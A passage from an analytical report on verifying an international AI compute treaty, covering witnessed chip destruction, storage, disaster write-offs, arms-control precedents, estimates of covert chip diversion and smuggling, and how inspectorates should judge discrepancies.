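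UN inspectors dug up the remains of Iraq's Scud missiles, checked them against Soviet deliveries, and accounted for 817 of the 819 that Iraq had bought. They could not do the same for anthrax. Iraq said that it had made about 8,500 litres and destroyed them all, but soil samples could show only that anthrax had been poured into the ground, not how much. In January 2003, two months before the American-led invasion, the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had offered no convincing evidence of the destruction. American investigators searched the country after the invasion and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden stocks in 1991.

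The gap in Iraq's accounts was therefore largely due to missing evidence, which Iraq could not supply even when it was telling the truth. Inspectors can still count the pieces in a pile of broken servers, as they could with the buried missiles, but chips melted in a furnace are as hard to count as the anthrax.

### Destroying a chip in front of inspectors

Baker proposes monitoring the plants that destroy chips with inspectors, who would watch the procedure, and with unattended surveillance equipment. He does not describe the procedure itself, but arms-control treaties offer useful models. The most detailed is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. A similar procedure for chips might run as follows.

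1. **Notice.** The state sends the inspectorate a list of the identifiers to be scrapped, with the place and date. The 14 days that Scher and colleagues would require before a transfer seems a reasonable period here too.
2. **Delivery.** The servers travel under seal, or a mobile shredder comes to the data centre, which avoids the journey.
3. **Identity check.** Retired chips normally still work, so each can sign a challenge and perform the timed calculation. Inspectors treat any that cannot as failed chips.
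4. **Destruction.** Staff shred the chips while the inspectors watch.
5. **Residue.** Inspectors weigh the fragments and keep a random sample for a laboratory.
6. **Certificate.** Both sides sign a record, and only then does the register show the chips as destroyed.

The procedure is weakest between the third and fourth steps, when somebody could swap a tested server for a dummy. The test bench should be in the same room as the shredder, and an inspector should keep each server in sight from the test until it is shredded. A camera alone would show boxes going into the shredder, but not whether the chips inside were real.

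Arms control negotiators have already had to decide what counts as destroyed. The INF Treaty required the two sides to cut launchers and other equipment at places that were not assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt the halves back together. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* specifies the cuts for each type. Breaking a chip's processor is not enough, because a repairer could move the memory stacks beside it to another processor. The shredder should reduce the whole package to pieces smaller than a centimetre. An H100's processor is about three centimetres across, so it would not survive intact.

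Weighing the fragments proves little by itself, since most of the weight is metal that a dummy chip would also contain. Inspectors can, however, identify the chip model by examining silicon fragments under a microscope. The state can melt everything and sell the metal only after the inspectors have taken their sample.

The inspectorate should also keep the public key of every chip reported destroyed. If a later response to a challenge verifies against one of those keys, either the chip survived or somebody copied its private key, and either would need an explanation.

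The state in the example would scrap 25,000 eight-chip servers a year. Testing them all at half an hour each would take about seven person-years, which is manageable. If inspectors had to rely on random checks instead, and 10,000 of the 200,000 chips were fake, testing 59 would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Inspecting scrapped chips also poses less risk to secrets than most inspections, because a chip's working memory empties when the power goes off and the inspectors don't have to enter a working data hall.

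Owners may still object to shredding chips they could sell, such as old H100s. The treaty need not prevent these sales, because a sold chip would move to another declared owner as an ordinary transfer and stay on the register. Governments that doubt the treaty will last have a more serious objection. Destruction is final, so if the agreement collapsed, a state that had shredded its old chips would be worse off than a rival that had kept them.

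### Storing chips until they are obsolete

Baker's alternative is to keep retired chips in storage until they are unusable or obsolete. Witnessing their destruction would then matter less. Seals would work well on the storage halls, because staff have little reason to open a hall of switched-off servers, and a few random checks a year would confirm that the chips inside were real. Governments that fear the treaty will collapse would also prefer this option, since they would keep the hardware.

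That last advantage is also the main objection. At 200,000 chips a year, a five-year rule would put a million chips in storage, as many as the state has in use. The state could expel the inspectors and use all the stored chips, as North Korea did with the spent fuel that inspectors had been monitoring. It would need power and cooling for them, but a state planning this could build that capacity openly for its declared fleet.

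A chip can remain useful after years in storage, where it hardly wears. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which better training methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year. If that continues, after five years one stored chip could do what took 243 chips when it went into storage.

Storage works better as a temporary step before destruction. If inspectors came once a month to witness the shredding, up to about 16,700 retired chips would be in storage at any time. If they came every three months, the number would reach 50,000, five times the detection goal. These chips still work and nobody needs them, so they are the easiest in the country to divert without disrupting anyone's work. The store therefore needs seals and cameras as good as those on the data hall.

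### When a data centre burns

In the running example, each site holds 10,000 chips. If a state persuaded inspectors that a fire had destroyed one site and all its chips, it could explain away the whole amount with that one claim.

A claim that a fire destroyed chips would be believable, because data centres sometimes burn. In March 2021 a fire in Strasbourg destroyed a five-storey building belonging to OVHcloud, a French hosting company. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, led officials to shut down more than 640 public systems, but the fire destroyed only 96 of them. An inspector therefore cannot reliably use the number of services that went offline to estimate how many machines were lost.

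War can do the same damage on a larger scale. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. In April a second group of Bahrain data centres failed, which took the whole region offline.

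Six and a half months after the strikes, on 15 September, Amazon announced that customers had permanently lost any data they had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). The announcements concern data and services, and the press reports give no count of wrecked servers. Some machines may have burned, some may have water damage, and some may only lack power. Amazon does not usually publish even the number of its data centres, so an outsider without a register could not estimate the loss.

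The struck sites were also ordinary cloud facilities. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says that AI data centres tend to be much larger and easier to hit, and that Emirati officials have raised the idea of building underground. Doing so might protect the chips, but satellite images would show less of the site, and a collapsed tunnel would be harder to search than a burnt-out hall.

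### What the debris can prove

A building fire seldom gets much hotter than 1,000 °C. Aluminium heat sinks melt at 660 °C and the solder that holds chips to their boards melts at a little over 200 °C, but silicon does not melt until 1,414 °C. The steel cases should also survive. If 10,000 H100s really burned, all 10,000 processors should still be in or under the remains of the 1,250 servers that held them.

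While the racks are still standing, inspectors need very few samples. If the state removed 2,500 of the chips before the fire, leaving a quarter of the slots empty, 11 random checks would again probably be enough to find an empty one. Two inspectors could do them in a day once the building was safe to enter.

A collapsed building is much harder to inspect, because the debris no longer lies in slots. The 10,000 processors weigh about 1.5 grams each, or about 15 kilograms in total, and would be mixed into more than 160 tonnes of wrecked servers plus the rubble of the building. Inspectors would have to divide the site into squares, sift a random sample of them and estimate the total, with a wide margin of error. An explosion makes this even harder by shattering and scattering the silicon.

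Floods leave better evidence, because every chip should still be in its slot with a readable label unless the water sweeps away the building. Many chips will work again after drying out. Inspectors should not accept a flood as a reason to write off chips, and should test each one as they would any other chip that the state reports as failed.

Debris shows how much hardware burned and often which model it was. It seldom identifies individual chips, because the heat will probably have destroyed their keys and labels. A state could therefore install old dead H100s that it had kept off the register in place of working ones, then set fire to the building. This would be expensive. The Wall Street Journal's figure of at least $50 billion per gigawatt implies about $500 million for a 10-megawatt site. The chips account for a little over $300 million of that, so the state would burn perhaps $190 million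 in building and other equipment. If an enemy's drones started the fire, the fraud would cost almost nothing extra, because the state would only have to remove the surviving servers and report them lost with the rest.

### Getting there in time

A crew loading one lorry an hour, with 40 servers in each, could clear the whole site in about 32 hours. Inspectors therefore need to see the site within a day or so to find evidence of what left, which will rarely be possible in a war. To prepare for this, the inspectorate should install battery-powered cameras on the doors that send pictures out of the country as they take them, and hold a standing contract for satellite images of any declared site that reports a disaster. If the images show thirty lorries in the yard the morning after a fire, the state might be honestly rescuing working machines, but it would then have to say where it took them.

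Inspectors have longer to collect evidence about what stayed at the site, provided nobody disturbs it. Under the INF Treaty, the owner of a demolished missile shelter had to leave the broken foundations visible to satellites for six months, or until an inspection was complete. A compute treaty could similarly forbid the owner to clear a wrecked data hall until inspectors had sampled it.

A state that wanted to keep inspectors out could give plenty of reasons, many of them genuine. The building may be close to collapse or contain unexploded weapons, police may have closed it as a crime scene, or, in the first week, survivors may still be under the rubble. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported that after the Gulf strikes the authorities cut the power, and even Amazon had to wait for permission to restore it. A government at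 war can also argue that a damage survey would help the enemy aim later strikes, which is close to what Iran has said about its bombed nuclear sites.

Inspectors cannot easily tell an honest refusal of access from a dishonest one, but they can keep all 10,000 chips on the register as missing until the refusal ends. Waiting is not safe, because 10,000 H100s diverted on 1 March and run until Amazon's announcement in September could have performed about 6 × 10^25 operations. But the state cannot write off the chips while it refuses, so an honest government has a reason to let somebody in, perhaps a team from a neutral country.

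The operator's nationality also matters. Amazon is an American company whose head office the Emirates do not control, so its inventory would be some check on an Emirati claim. A national operator's inventory would add little to its government's claim.

### How arms treaties treat accidents

Weapons are also lost in crashes, fires and sinkings, and negotiators have had to decide how far to trust the owner's account of a loss. Three treaties from the end of the Cold War set different rules for this.

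| Treaty | Notice of the loss | What backs up the claim | Limit on claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | within 48 hours | the other side may inspect the spot | none stated |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | within 7 days | documents within 90 days | 1.5% of holdings in each category |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons (1991) | required | the owner's own judgement | none stated |

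The conventional forces treaty obliged its members to cut their tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons to agreed levels. Its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction* let a state count accidental losses towards the cuts, but only up to 1.5 per cent of what it had declared at signature. A state that had declared 10,000 tanks could claim at most 150. Accidental losses beyond that did not reduce the number it had to destroy. If the circumstances of a loss were unclear, it did not count until the states had resolved the matter.

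The same protocol limited the other ways to remove tanks from the count without the full destruction procedure. A state could put about 1 per cent of its tanks on display in museums and use 2.5 per cent as targets for gunners. Including tanks lost in accidents, the limit came to about 5 per cent. The negotiators had evidently seen the problem that Baker raises for chips, that several small allowances add up.

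The missile treaties probably worked without a cap because missiles were few and large. With fewer than 2,700 to eliminate, each side could investigate every reported accident. Under START I, a missile merely damaged beyond repair did not count as an accidental loss, and its owner still had to eliminate it under the normal rules.

Chips are closer to tanks in number, so a cap makes sense, but 1.5 per cent would be far too high. It would let the state in the example write off 15,000 chips on paper evidence, more than the whole detection goal. If inspectors allotted 2,500 chips to this route, the cap would be 0.25 per cent. The cap should also cover the life of the treaty, as the tank limit covered the whole reduction, because a yearly allowance of 2,500 would total 25,000 in ten years.

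A cap that low should cover only losses for which the state can show no debris, because applying it to every loss would be unjust to a country whose data centres had been bombed. Chips that inspectors have found in the debris can come off the register in any number. The rest would stay on it as missing, and if the treaty limited the size of the fleet, the state could not buy replacements for them. An owner who had really lost the chips would then have good reason to guard the wreckage until the inspectors arrived.

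## Estimating how much compute could leak

A state that meant to cheat could take a few thousand chips a year by each of several routes, such as staged fires and lorry thefts, and stay below the level at which inspectors would react. An inspectorate therefore has to add up the chips that could get past it by all routes over several years, and work out how much computation they could do.

### Adding up the routes

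The number of hidden chips is

hidden chips = dummies + years × (false failures + false scrappings + false transit losses) − hidden chips that have worn out

Dummy chips add to the total only once, because each has to stay in its slot for as long as the real chip is away. Losses through the other routes accumulate each year. Chips that the state never declared are a separate item, since they were never in the records.

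The sum is the largest leak that inspectors could not rule out, which may be far more than a cautious state would risk. For example, if inspectors check 300 chips and find no dummies, they still cannot rule out nearly 10,000 dummies, but a state that wanted a 95 per cent chance of passing that check could install only about 170. The larger figure is more useful to inspectors because other governments will worry about the leak that inspectors cannot exclude.

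The table applies the sum to the running example of a million H100s over five years, under two regimes. All the inputs are assumptions. Under the first regime, inspectors test the chips in the racks but accept paperwork for any chip that has been removed. Under the second, the state must produce the remains of every chip it writes off.

| Assumed input | Paper records only | Remains demanded |
|---|---|---|
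| Dummies | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| False failures a year | 10,000 | part of the 2,300 below |
| False scrappings a year | 10,000 | part of the 2,300 below |
| False transit losses a year | none | part of the 2,300 below |
| Write-offs a year with no matching remains | not checked | 2,300 (1% of 230,000) |
| **Hidden after five years, before wear** | **110,000 (11% of the fleet)** | **12,500 (1.25%)** |

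With paper records, inspectors who knew the honest failure rate only roughly would probably miss 10,000 false failures when they tested a year's total. Repeating the test every year would help little, because an estimate that is too high one year will probably be too high the next. The 10,000 false scrappings would be just as hard to spot among the 200,000 chips retired each year. The first regime has no transit losses because forging a scrapping certificate is easier than staging a robbery.

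The 1 per cent in the second regime is a guess, since no inspectorate has collected dead chips on this scale. It covers processors too badly burnt to identify, servers swapped on the way to the shredder, unregistered dead chips the state surrendered in place of working ones, and occasional lost loads. The 1,000 dummies correspond to 3,000 random checks a year instead of 300.

Even under the second regime, the state gains more than 10,000 chips before the end of the fourth year. It gains 3,300 in the first year and 2,300 in each later one, always well below the 10,000 that the inspectorate is trying to catch within a year. A treaty would therefore need a second, lower limit on total unexplained losses over its whole life.

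### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Paper records: 110,000 becomes | Remains demanded: 12,500 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| a fifth as many dummies | 102,000 | 11,700 |
| half as many false or unmatched write-offs | 60,000 | 6,750 |
| twice as many false or unmatched write-offs | 210,000 | 24,000 |
| hidden chips wear out at 3% a year | 101,000 | 11,500 |
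| hidden chips wear out at 10% a year | 84,000 | 9,500 |
| hidden chips wear out at 20% a year | 64,000 | 7,300 |

After five years, the size of the leak depends mostly on write-offs and little on dummies. The assumed numbers of dummies are probably too high, because a dummy that stays in its slot for five years faces five rounds of checks. To have even a 5 per cent chance of passing all five, the state could install only about 2,000 dummies under the first regime and 200 under the second.

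Under the second regime, a dummy also hides a diverted chip only temporarily. The chip it replaces will reach retirement age within five years, and the state will then have to bring a real H100 to the shredder or explain why it can't. With paper records, the state can list the dummy as scrapped and never have to produce a real chip.

The second regime works only as well as inspectors match remains to write-offs. If they accepted about 9.5 per cent of write-offs without a match, instead of 1 per cent, the state would gain as many chips as it would with paper records. This could happen even without skilled forgery, if inspectors got into the habit of accepting bare circuit boards or waived the test when the queue at the shredder grew too long.

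The number of hidden chips also depends on how long honest owners keep theirs. If they kept them for ten years instead of five, yearly write-offs would fall from 230,000 to 130,000, and the same 1 per cent would leave 7,500 hidden chips after five years.

If the state in the first regime uses false write-offs, it has to buy 100,000 replacements over the five years to keep its declared fleet at a million. These would cost about $3 billion at the price that Scher and colleagues give for H100s. The purchases would not look suspicious, because the books would show an equal number of chips leaving. Replacing the diverted chips with dummies avoids this expense, but the declared data centres lose the use of those chips.

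### From hidden chips to training runs

At about 10^22 operations per chip per year, 110,000 H100s could perform 1.2 × 10^27 operations in a year and 12,500 could perform 1.4 × 10^26. But the state could start using the chips before the five years were over. The table shows how long after the start of the scheme the state would reach each limit in the treaty proposals if it installed all the dummies on the first day, diverted the rest at a steady rate and used every hidden chip for one training run. The table does not account for wear.

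| Limit on a training run | Paper records only | Remains demanded |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10^25 operations | 1 month | 7 months |
| 10^27 operations | 2.6 years | 8.5 years |

Dummies matter most for the lowest limit. Under the second regime, the chips they replace would supply about nine-tenths of the covert compute in the first month, because the state has those chips from the first day, while it has gained few through false write-offs. For the highest limit, they would supply less than a tenth. An inspectorate that enforces a low limit should therefore focus on checking the racks frequently, while one that enforces a high limit should focus on the chips reported dead.

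### Why a leaked chip is worth less

A hidden data centre would be a worse place to run chips than a declared one, because its operators have no warranty, may have improvised the cooling, and can't easily ask the manufacturer for help. The published failure rates for AI chips come from openly run clusters, and there seem to be none from smuggled or hidden ones, so the failure rates of 3, 10 and 20 per cent in the table are guesses.

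Wear would give other states only limited protection, because a hidden stock of chips could last for years. If 3 per cent of the chips failed each year and nobody repaired them, half would still be working after 23 years. At 10 per cent, half would still be working after six or seven years. China's repair shops, which already bring banned H100s back into service, would lengthen these times. Some newly diverted chips could also serve as spares, which would hide the effect of wear for as long as the leak continued.

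Unlike a server falsely reported as scrapped, a chip falsely reported as failed arrives without the carrier board it needs, which holds eight H100s and links them at high speed. After five years of the first regime, the state would have 50,000 single chips and need 6,250 of these boards. It could take them from servers that it really had scrapped, since no rule so far requires anyone to surrender them. Inspectors could close this gap cheaply by having the boards shredded along with the chips.

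Different chip models are also awkward to combine. In most large training runs the chips work in step, so each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes. Operators can give weaker chips less work, but that takes more engineering, and the chips' small memories limit how far this can go. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that delays and memory limits make it very uneconomical to build the equivalent of an H100 from hundreds of small chips. A state would therefore gain little by adding consumer hardware to its diverted H100s.

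False scrapping yields the oldest chips in the fleet. If the 50,000 chips falsely scrapped over five years were A100s, with about 32 per cent of an H100's speed, the first regime's leak would shrink from 110,000 to about 76,000 H100-equivalents. Chips already in service have stayed useful for longer than their owners' talk of obsolescence suggests. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, points out that developers trained frontier models on earlier generations for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, including the largest seven, still ran mainly on the H100's generation. That generation went on sale in 2022, so it is now about as old as its predecessors were when developers stopped using them for their largest runs. Its age would matter mainly to a state trying to keep up with the leading developers.

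Power and cooling are a more serious obstacle for the larger leak. Its 110,000 chips would need about 110 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, though they do not rule it out. Scher and Thiergart are less reassured, because a state could use many smaller sites instead. They think it could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each. Twenty-two such clusters would hold the larger leak, and three would hold the smaller leak of 12,500 chips. They also consider the differences in cooling relatively easy to disguise, and think it is feasible, though not trivial, for a state to covertly set up hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over many sites.

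Scher and Thiergart also cite a trend in which chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If it continues for five years, a hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s will need about 1 megawatt instead of 10. That only helps a state that can divert new chips, which are the ones inspectors can track from the factory.

### What escapes when nobody keeps an inventory

Nobody has run a compute register, so there is no record of leaks from one. The closest evidence comes from American export controls, which forbid certain sales but do not require anyone to count the chips afterwards. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the AI computing power there. The top of its range, 1.6 million, would be more than half.

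The estimate depends heavily on two disputed cases. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions, and Megaspeed for 111,000, which together make up about nine-tenths of the total. If Megaspeed's chips are all in place, as Nvidia told Tom's Hardware (*Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, 2025), the alleged total falls to about 171,000. Epoch AI allows for such errors by assuming that reports of smuggling are about 80 per cent accurate.

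The paper's central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because investigators seem to detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. The researchers think smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, since catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. The detection rate is very uncertain, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote.

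The second method counts dealers in China. It assumes that 38 to 150 of them operated in 2024, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds chips that buyers obtained without a dealer. Epoch AI averages the results of the two methods, and acknowledges that this narrows the interval and raises the median. The narrowing would be justified if the two methods' errors were independent, but they may not be, because both methods rely on press reports and probably count some of the same chips.

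Other estimates are similar, but they draw on some of the same work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Its researchers estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, but he started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its count of dealers on the CNAS work. The agreement among the three estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

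Investigators suspect far more diversion than they can document. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that studies illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 430 H100s.

The smuggling figures suggest that the paper-records regime is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, about 2.2 per cent of the world's stock at the end of that year. The state in the example loses 110,000 chips in five years, which is also 2.2 per cent of its fleet a year. The exact match is a coincidence, but the two rates are of the same order of magnitude. Smugglers had to hide from exporters and customs officers, while a cheating government would control its own customs service. On the other hand,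 smugglers mostly divert new chips during a sale, before anyone has installed them, and an inspectorate would at least test the racks.

Epoch AI attributes part of the increase in smuggling between 2024 and 2025 to tighter American controls, which gave buyers more reason to smuggle. A treaty that made chips scarce would have the same effect, so estimates based on leak rates from before the treaty might be too low.

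### The share that Plan A leaves untracked

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Under this proposal, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both countries can audit. Developers keep working under a ceiling on AI capabilities, which the two governments raise together. A supplement on covert projects estimates how many chips would escape these controls.

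Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped to write the plan, estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, most of them in data centres too large to hide and the rest through customer records from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. The supplement gives a range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent (an 80 per cent interval) for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that the United States carries out the policy competently and that China starts a competent diversion effort one year before the deal. The blog's figure leaves 1.5 per cent of chips unfound, slightly above the top of that range. In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent.

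These percentages cover chips hidden when the deal begins, whereas the 12,500 chips in the running example leak out afterwards. A state in Plan A's position could have both kinds. If the opening count missed 1.5 per cent of the million chips, the state would start with 15,000 hidden chips, more than it could gain in five years under the stricter regime.

The 1.5 per cent is optimistic compared with what anyone has achieved so far. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators using public sources would leave about 5 per cent of chips unexplained, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling to China alone is 3 per cent of the world's stock. A figure below 3 per cent is possible, because governments could demand sales records that researchers never see, and an honest Chinese government might find many smuggled chips by asking its own companies. But that depends on Chinese cooperation,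 and the estimate is supposed to hold even if China cheats. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say that about 99 per cent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. That figure includes chips that nobody has found yet.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan's "trustless" verification still requires each side to trust the other's opening declaration, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the rules for classifying chips. He adds that the project concedes many of the essential systems do not exist yet. The objection about the opening declaration seems the strongest, because accurate accounting afterward cannot correct a false declaration.

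### Who can live with a small leak

The AI Futures Project thinks that a leak of this size is tolerable for now. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the team argues that a covert project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading developers had before the deal, would struggle to stay hidden, and would find it hard to use the best legal AI systems to speed up its research because of monitoring. The team estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that such a project would develop AI matching top human experts, undetected, before 2040, and a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal itself would collapse or badly degrade by then.

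According to Astral Codex Ten, the hidden 1.5 per cent of compute would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. That is one reason the plan aims to finish its work within a decade or two. Another is that chips and training methods are improving, and the deal stops working once a few scattered supercomputers are enough to build a dangerous system.

One reader of the plan asked whether a covert team might find a far more efficient design, perhaps one modelled on the brain. The project replied that such jumps have been rare, and that people have long tried to build brain-like systems without success. This is a reasonable forecast but a weaker basis for inspection, because inspectors would have no way to notice the jump.

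Scher and Thiergart take the opposite view of small leaks, because developers can combine clusters in different places. Scher and colleagues go further and set very low limits. They think governments could verifiably bring most AI chips into monitored sites, but that this gets harder as fewer chips are allowed outside them. One of the main difficulties they list is showing convincingly that a country is not running a secret project on undeclared chips.

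Much of this disagreement arises because the treaties differ in what they let other developers do. Under Plan A, monitored developers keep advancing with far more chips than any covert project has, so a hidden cluster starts behind and probably stays there. If a treaty forbids large training runs, a violator with 12,500 chips has no lawful competitor, and its systems could become the most capable in the world, which might defeat the treaty's purpose.

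Plan A's tolerance for leaks also has a drawback. The researcher Tom Davidson worries that the plan builds up "dry tinder", a huge stock of chips that governments hold back from dangerous research but could quickly redirect if the deal broke down. A treaty that kept the total number of chips small would leave fewer chips to redirect, but each leaked chip would matter more.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking chips does not fundamentally break down as limits fall, because inspectors follow each chip individually. They accept that lower limits would make it easier to obtain enough chips outside the agreement, for example during transport. Calculations based on write-offs suggest that this is a large concession. Inspectors could leave up to about 8 per cent of write-offs unmatched for five years, and the hidden chips would still be too few to break a limit of 10^27 operations within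 a year, even if none had worn out. At 10^25, the allowance would be only 0.08 per cent. At 10^24, it would be 18 chips a year, or a little over two servers, assuming the state installs no dummies.

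## Deciding what a discrepancy means

If a treaty tolerated only a few unexplained chips a year, inspectors would have to follow up shortages that look trivial. Suppose they count the chips at one of a state's 100 sites and cannot find 40 of the site's 10,000. The missing chips would fill five servers and cost about $1.25 million. Most shortages of this size will have an ordinary explanation, such as an unrecorded delivery, but the 40 chips could also be the visible part of a much larger diversion.

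### From a shortage to a finding

The inspectorate could follow up the 40 chips in these steps, with illustrative deadlines:

1. On the same day, inspectors recheck the records. They look for mistyped identifiers, and search for the missing chips on other sites' lists and in the account for chips in transit.
2. Within two days, they recount the site, including the spare cages and repair benches. No hardware leaves the building in the meantime.
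3. Within a week, the state explains the shortage in writing and supplies evidence, preferably records that it submitted before the count.
4. Inspectors visit the place where the state says the chips went, and interview the technicians, drivers and guards separately.
5. They inspect other sites at short notice, several on the same day if possible, starting with those that exchange hardware with the first.
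6. After thirty days, the inspectorate reports to the treaty's members what is still missing, how the state explained it, and how much of the explanation inspectors could confirm.

The IAEA (2022) calls a mismatch between records, or between the records and what inspectors see, a discrepancy. If nobody can explain it, the agency may conclude that material is missing. A significant shortage, a refusal of access or a tampered seal may be an anomaly, which is a sign of diversion or something that stops the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. The agency usually sends a state the results of each inspection within 60 days. A compute inspectorate would need to be faster, because 10,000 diverted H100s could perform nearly 2 × 10^25 operations in that time.

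### Who decides

The IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, decides whether a state has broken its agreement. Inspectors report to the director general, who reports to the Board. According to an older IAEA guide, the Board must first satisfy itself that there is a case to answer. If it finds non-compliance, it must tell the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Belfer Center's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* notes that the agency's founding statute covers this process in a single paragraph. Governments prefer to leave the process vague, partly because they know that others could use it against them.

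In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, but the inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. The United States then supplied satellite images of two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. In February 1993 the agency asked to see them in a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine visits a state has agreed to. North Korea refused, and in April the Board found it in non-compliance, although nobody had shown that any plutonium had gone into a weapon.

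The Board has said that special inspections should happen only on rare occasions. The Washington Institute argues that this should mean whenever the agency needs one. A compute treaty could make some visits to undeclared buildings routine, so that asking for one would not amount to an accusation.

### What the evidence has to show

A statistical alarm means only that an honest state would rarely produce such a result. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for its agreements with most countries, defines the inspectors' technical conclusion as the amount of material unaccounted for, with the limits of accuracy, and leaves the question of guilt to the Board.

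The usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities (Carlson 2022, *IAEA safeguards*), so the IAEA's Board would have to think diversion more likely than not. But the model safeguards agreement lets the Board report a state when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Carlson says the negotiators added this because they doubted that anyone could prove diversion in practice. The agreement also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to find a weapon. A state's refusal to cooperate can also be enough for a finding.

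A compute treaty could copy this rule, and inspectors would then not need to find the covert facility. But an inspectorate with poor methods could never verify that no chips have been diverted, so it would have grounds to act against every state. The model agreement therefore requires the Board to consider how much assurance its measures could provide, and to give the state every reasonable chance to reassure the Board.

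The Board also has discretion over whether to find a state in non-compliance. It considered undeclared nuclear work in South Korea and Egypt very serious but did not make that finding against either state. Carlson points to poor training and weak regulators in both countries, which suggested carelessness rather than a weapons programme. But Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, asked in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) why the Board had not reported the two states to the Security Council, and called for a consistent response to future cases.

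Politics affects these decisions too. On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing of Iran began, the IAEA Board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China were among the three (Murphy 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*). A key issue was Iran's failure, after years of investigation, to credibly explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to OODA Loop's *UN nuclear watchdog board finds Iran not complying with obligations*. If the suspect in a compute treaty were the United States or China, it could veto any Security Council action.

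### Sixty false alarms a year

Counting chips at an honest site with tidy records should not set off an alarm, but statistical tests of the site's claims about failed chips sometimes will. Suppose inspectors test each site's reported failures every month and accept a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on each test. An honest state with 100 sites would face 1,200 tests a year and set off 60 false alarms on average, with only about one month in 170 free of them. The goal in the running example was a 5 per cent chance of flagging an honest state in a whole year, so each test needs a far lower false-alarm rate.

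The table shows the downside of a stricter limit. It assumes that a site's genuine chip failures average the 25 per month that inspectors expect, with a standard deviation (σ) of 10.

| False-alarm rate per test | False alarms a year | Chance of catching 33 false failures at one site in one month | Smallest monthly excess caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95% | 33 chips |
| 1% | 12 | 83% | 40 chips |
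| 0.1% | about 1 | 58% | 47 chips |
| 0.004% | 0.05 | 26% | 56 chips |

The last row meets the goal, but a patient state could exploit it. If the state reported 10,000 false failures, spread evenly across its sites and over the year, each site's monthly figure would rise by only about 8. This would set off about one alarm all year, which inspectors might dismiss as chance.

Inspectors could instead add up the figures from all the sites each month. The honest variations partly cancel, so σ for the total is 10 × √100, or 100 chips. The state's 833 false failures a month would set off an alarm almost at once, even with a limit strict enough to meet the yearly goal. However, the combined test would have only a 2 per cent chance of detecting 56 false failures at one site, which the site's own test would detect 95 per cent of the time.

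Adding up the sites also doesn't correct an error they all share, such as a wrong estimate of the rate at which chips genuinely fail. If inspectors expected 3 per cent a year and the true rate were 3.3 per cent, a state that had diverted nothing would set off the combined alarm in nearly half of all months.

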